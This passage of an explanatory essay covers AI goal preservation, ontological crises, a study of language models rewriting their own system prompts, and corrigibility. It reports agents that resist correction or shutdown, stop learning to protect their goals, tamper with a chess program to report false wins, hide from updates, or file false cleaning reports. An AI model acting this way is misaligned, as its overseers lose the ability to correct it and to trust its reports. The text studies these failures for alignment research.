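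"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original goal, and the proof assumes that this goal is right. The realistic agent protects its goal even if the goal is wrong, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually would have an incentive to stop learning, since later versions of it might pursue something else. Protecting the goal also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. The chess agent could leave its goal alone and alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

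### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to Omohundro's argument itself. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all through the first day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half finished on the second. On their view, she wasn't irrational on either day, because on the first she was working towards her goal and on the second she no longer had it.

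In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button. At that moment she still wanted the wall to be blue, and she knowingly chose something that would prevent it. Another participant separates two quantities that an agent might try to maximise:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] or E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the agent's values today, and Vₜ is its values at time t. The first agent judges the whole future by today's values, like the realistic chess player, so it protects them. The second judges each moment by the values it has at that moment, so it would like to switch at once to values that are easy to satisfy. One of the philosophers replied that their argument requires neither kind of agent. They claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to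 drop its goal, not that the agent gains anything by doing so or that AI systems will do it.

The critic seems right about Marian, because anyone who really wants the wall to be blue on the second day has a reason to press the button. But an agent could care about a goal only while it has that goal. The philosophers accept that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, such as having been built to care about the future as people do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. A bias is weaker than a requirement, so this result is compatible with the timing argument.

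The dispute affects how much an observer can infer from a change of objective. If rationality required agents to preserve their goals, a change made by a highly capable agent would be good evidence that the new goal served the old one. If there is only a bias toward preserving them, the evidence is weaker, and the observer has to find out how that particular agent values its future, which nobody can yet do reliably for a language model.

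### When the world no longer fits the goal

Learning something new may make an agent unable to keep its goal, even if it wants to. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent states its goal in terms of its model of the world. If it replaces that model with a better one, the things its goal refers to may not exist in the new model. For example, an agent with the goal of saving souls would have this problem if its best theory of the world had no souls in it.

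De Blanc proposed matching the two models by how they behave. The agent looks for a way to translate new states into old ones so that, as nearly as possible, each action has corresponding effects in both models. It then gives each new state the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

Suppose a robot believes that its building has two rooms, A on the left and B on the right, and its goal is to be in A. It then discovers that the building has three rooms in a row and that each move takes it only one room along. The left room clearly corresponds to A and the right room to B, but the middle room is ambiguous. The robot can reach it by moving right from the left room, which in its old model leads to B, or by moving left from the right room, which in its old model leads to A. A reasonable compromise is to count the middle room as half A and half B, which gives it half the value of A.

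The owner might disagree. If the owner wanted the robot in A because the charger was there, the middle room has either full value or none, depending on whether the charger is in it. The translation can't reflect this, because it uses only facts about how the robot moves. To restate the goal well, the robot would need to know why the owner chose that goal.

Everitt and colleagues' result doesn't help when an agent encounters states that its current utility function can't describe. A realistic agent judges changes by its current function, but that function doesn't assign a value to those states. Any new version will have to add something, and there may be no fact about which addition is faithful to the old goal. This differs from drift because the agent can't go on as before.

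### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Current language models can already revise their own written objectives if given the tools. Stroganov (2026) gave six models these tools in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Each model began with an empty system prompt, wrote a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or announced that it was finished. The model was instructed to create a better version of itself in some runs and a happier version in others, and was given no goal in the rest. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54, most of them limited to 20 versions.

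The stopping point depended more on the model than on the instruction. Stroganov also checked whether the changes in the "better version" runs were real improvements. For a sample of changes, the model answered one of its own test questions under both the old and the new prompt. The same model, using the old prompt, then compared the two answers without being told which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

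| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Gemini-3 Pro chose to stop in two of its nine runs, but it was no longer available when Stroganov carried out the check.

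When Stroganov let one run continue past the limit, GPT-4o produced 101 versions without stopping. It called the fiftieth a "remarkable evolution", although the new prompt mostly swapped one adjective for another, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". Almost any edit can count as progress towards a "better version", so the goal gave the models no obvious reason to stop.

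The check has weaknesses. GPT-4o reversed its verdict in all 20 comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, as would a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first. This could mean that the two prompts produced equally good answers, or that GPT-4o was a poor judge. The eight-to-three split against GPT-5.1's new prompts is weak evidence that they were worse, since eleven tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

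Stroganov also found that the values of honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted even through the run of 101 versions, though their wording kept changing. A search of 134 prompts from the runs with no assigned goal found no words such as "domination", "deception" or "overthrow". Stroganov notes that this measures the wording of the prompts, not the models' behavior.

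The prompts are good evidence of how a model describes itself when it is free to choose the wording. They also show that its declared objective can stay much the same through many edits, but not which objective it acts on. A model with bad aims would hardly need to write "deception" in its instructions, and one that writes "honesty" may only be repeating a word common in descriptions of AI assistants. The audit found that large changes of wording had no detectable effect on the answers, so there is no reason to assume that stable wording means stable behaviour. The models also edited only the instructions added on top of their training, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would protect the goals they learned in training.

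### Goals that accept updates

If an agent's goal might be wrong, its designers need to be able to change it. Researchers call a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no reason to avoid being updated properly or shut down. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn an ordinary goal into a corrigible one without making the agent worse at its task.

Suppose a cleaning robot expects to earn 10 points under its present goal. Its designers plan an update that will make it do something else, after which it would earn only 2 points under its present goal. It could prevent the update by hiding from them, but it would then clean less and earn 9 points. An ordinary agent would hide, because 9 is more than 2.

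Under the transformation, the robot predicts what each action would earn if it could block the update without any effort. Continuing to clean would earn 10, while hiding would earn 9 because the robot would waste time hiding when it didn't need to. If the robot accepts the update, its reward is the predicted amount, so it keeps cleaning and lets the designers make their change. The robot has to be *myopic*, meaning that it makes each choice for the sake of that one prediction and doesn't try to influence later ones. Hudson also extends the method to cover new agents the robot might build and to discourage the robot from deliberately changing its own goal. In experiments in two small grid worlds, agents learned the transformed goals and behaved as intended.

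The robot's reward doesn't depend on the content of the update, so it will accept a bad update as readily as a good one. Suppose the designers replace "clean the rooms" with "maximise the number of rooms reported clean", thinking this is a more precise version of the same goal. The robot gets a reward of 10 either way, and it gains nothing by warning them that it could now file reports without cleaning. The method also relies on people to decide in advance which updates are proper, so if an intruder sends one, someone other than the robot has to notice.

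Corrigibility removes the robot's reason to resist a change, but the designers still have to work out whether the new objective describes their goal better than the old one. If somebody spots the false reports before they do much harm, corrigibility also makes the designers' mistakes easier to undo, because the robot will accept the next update too.
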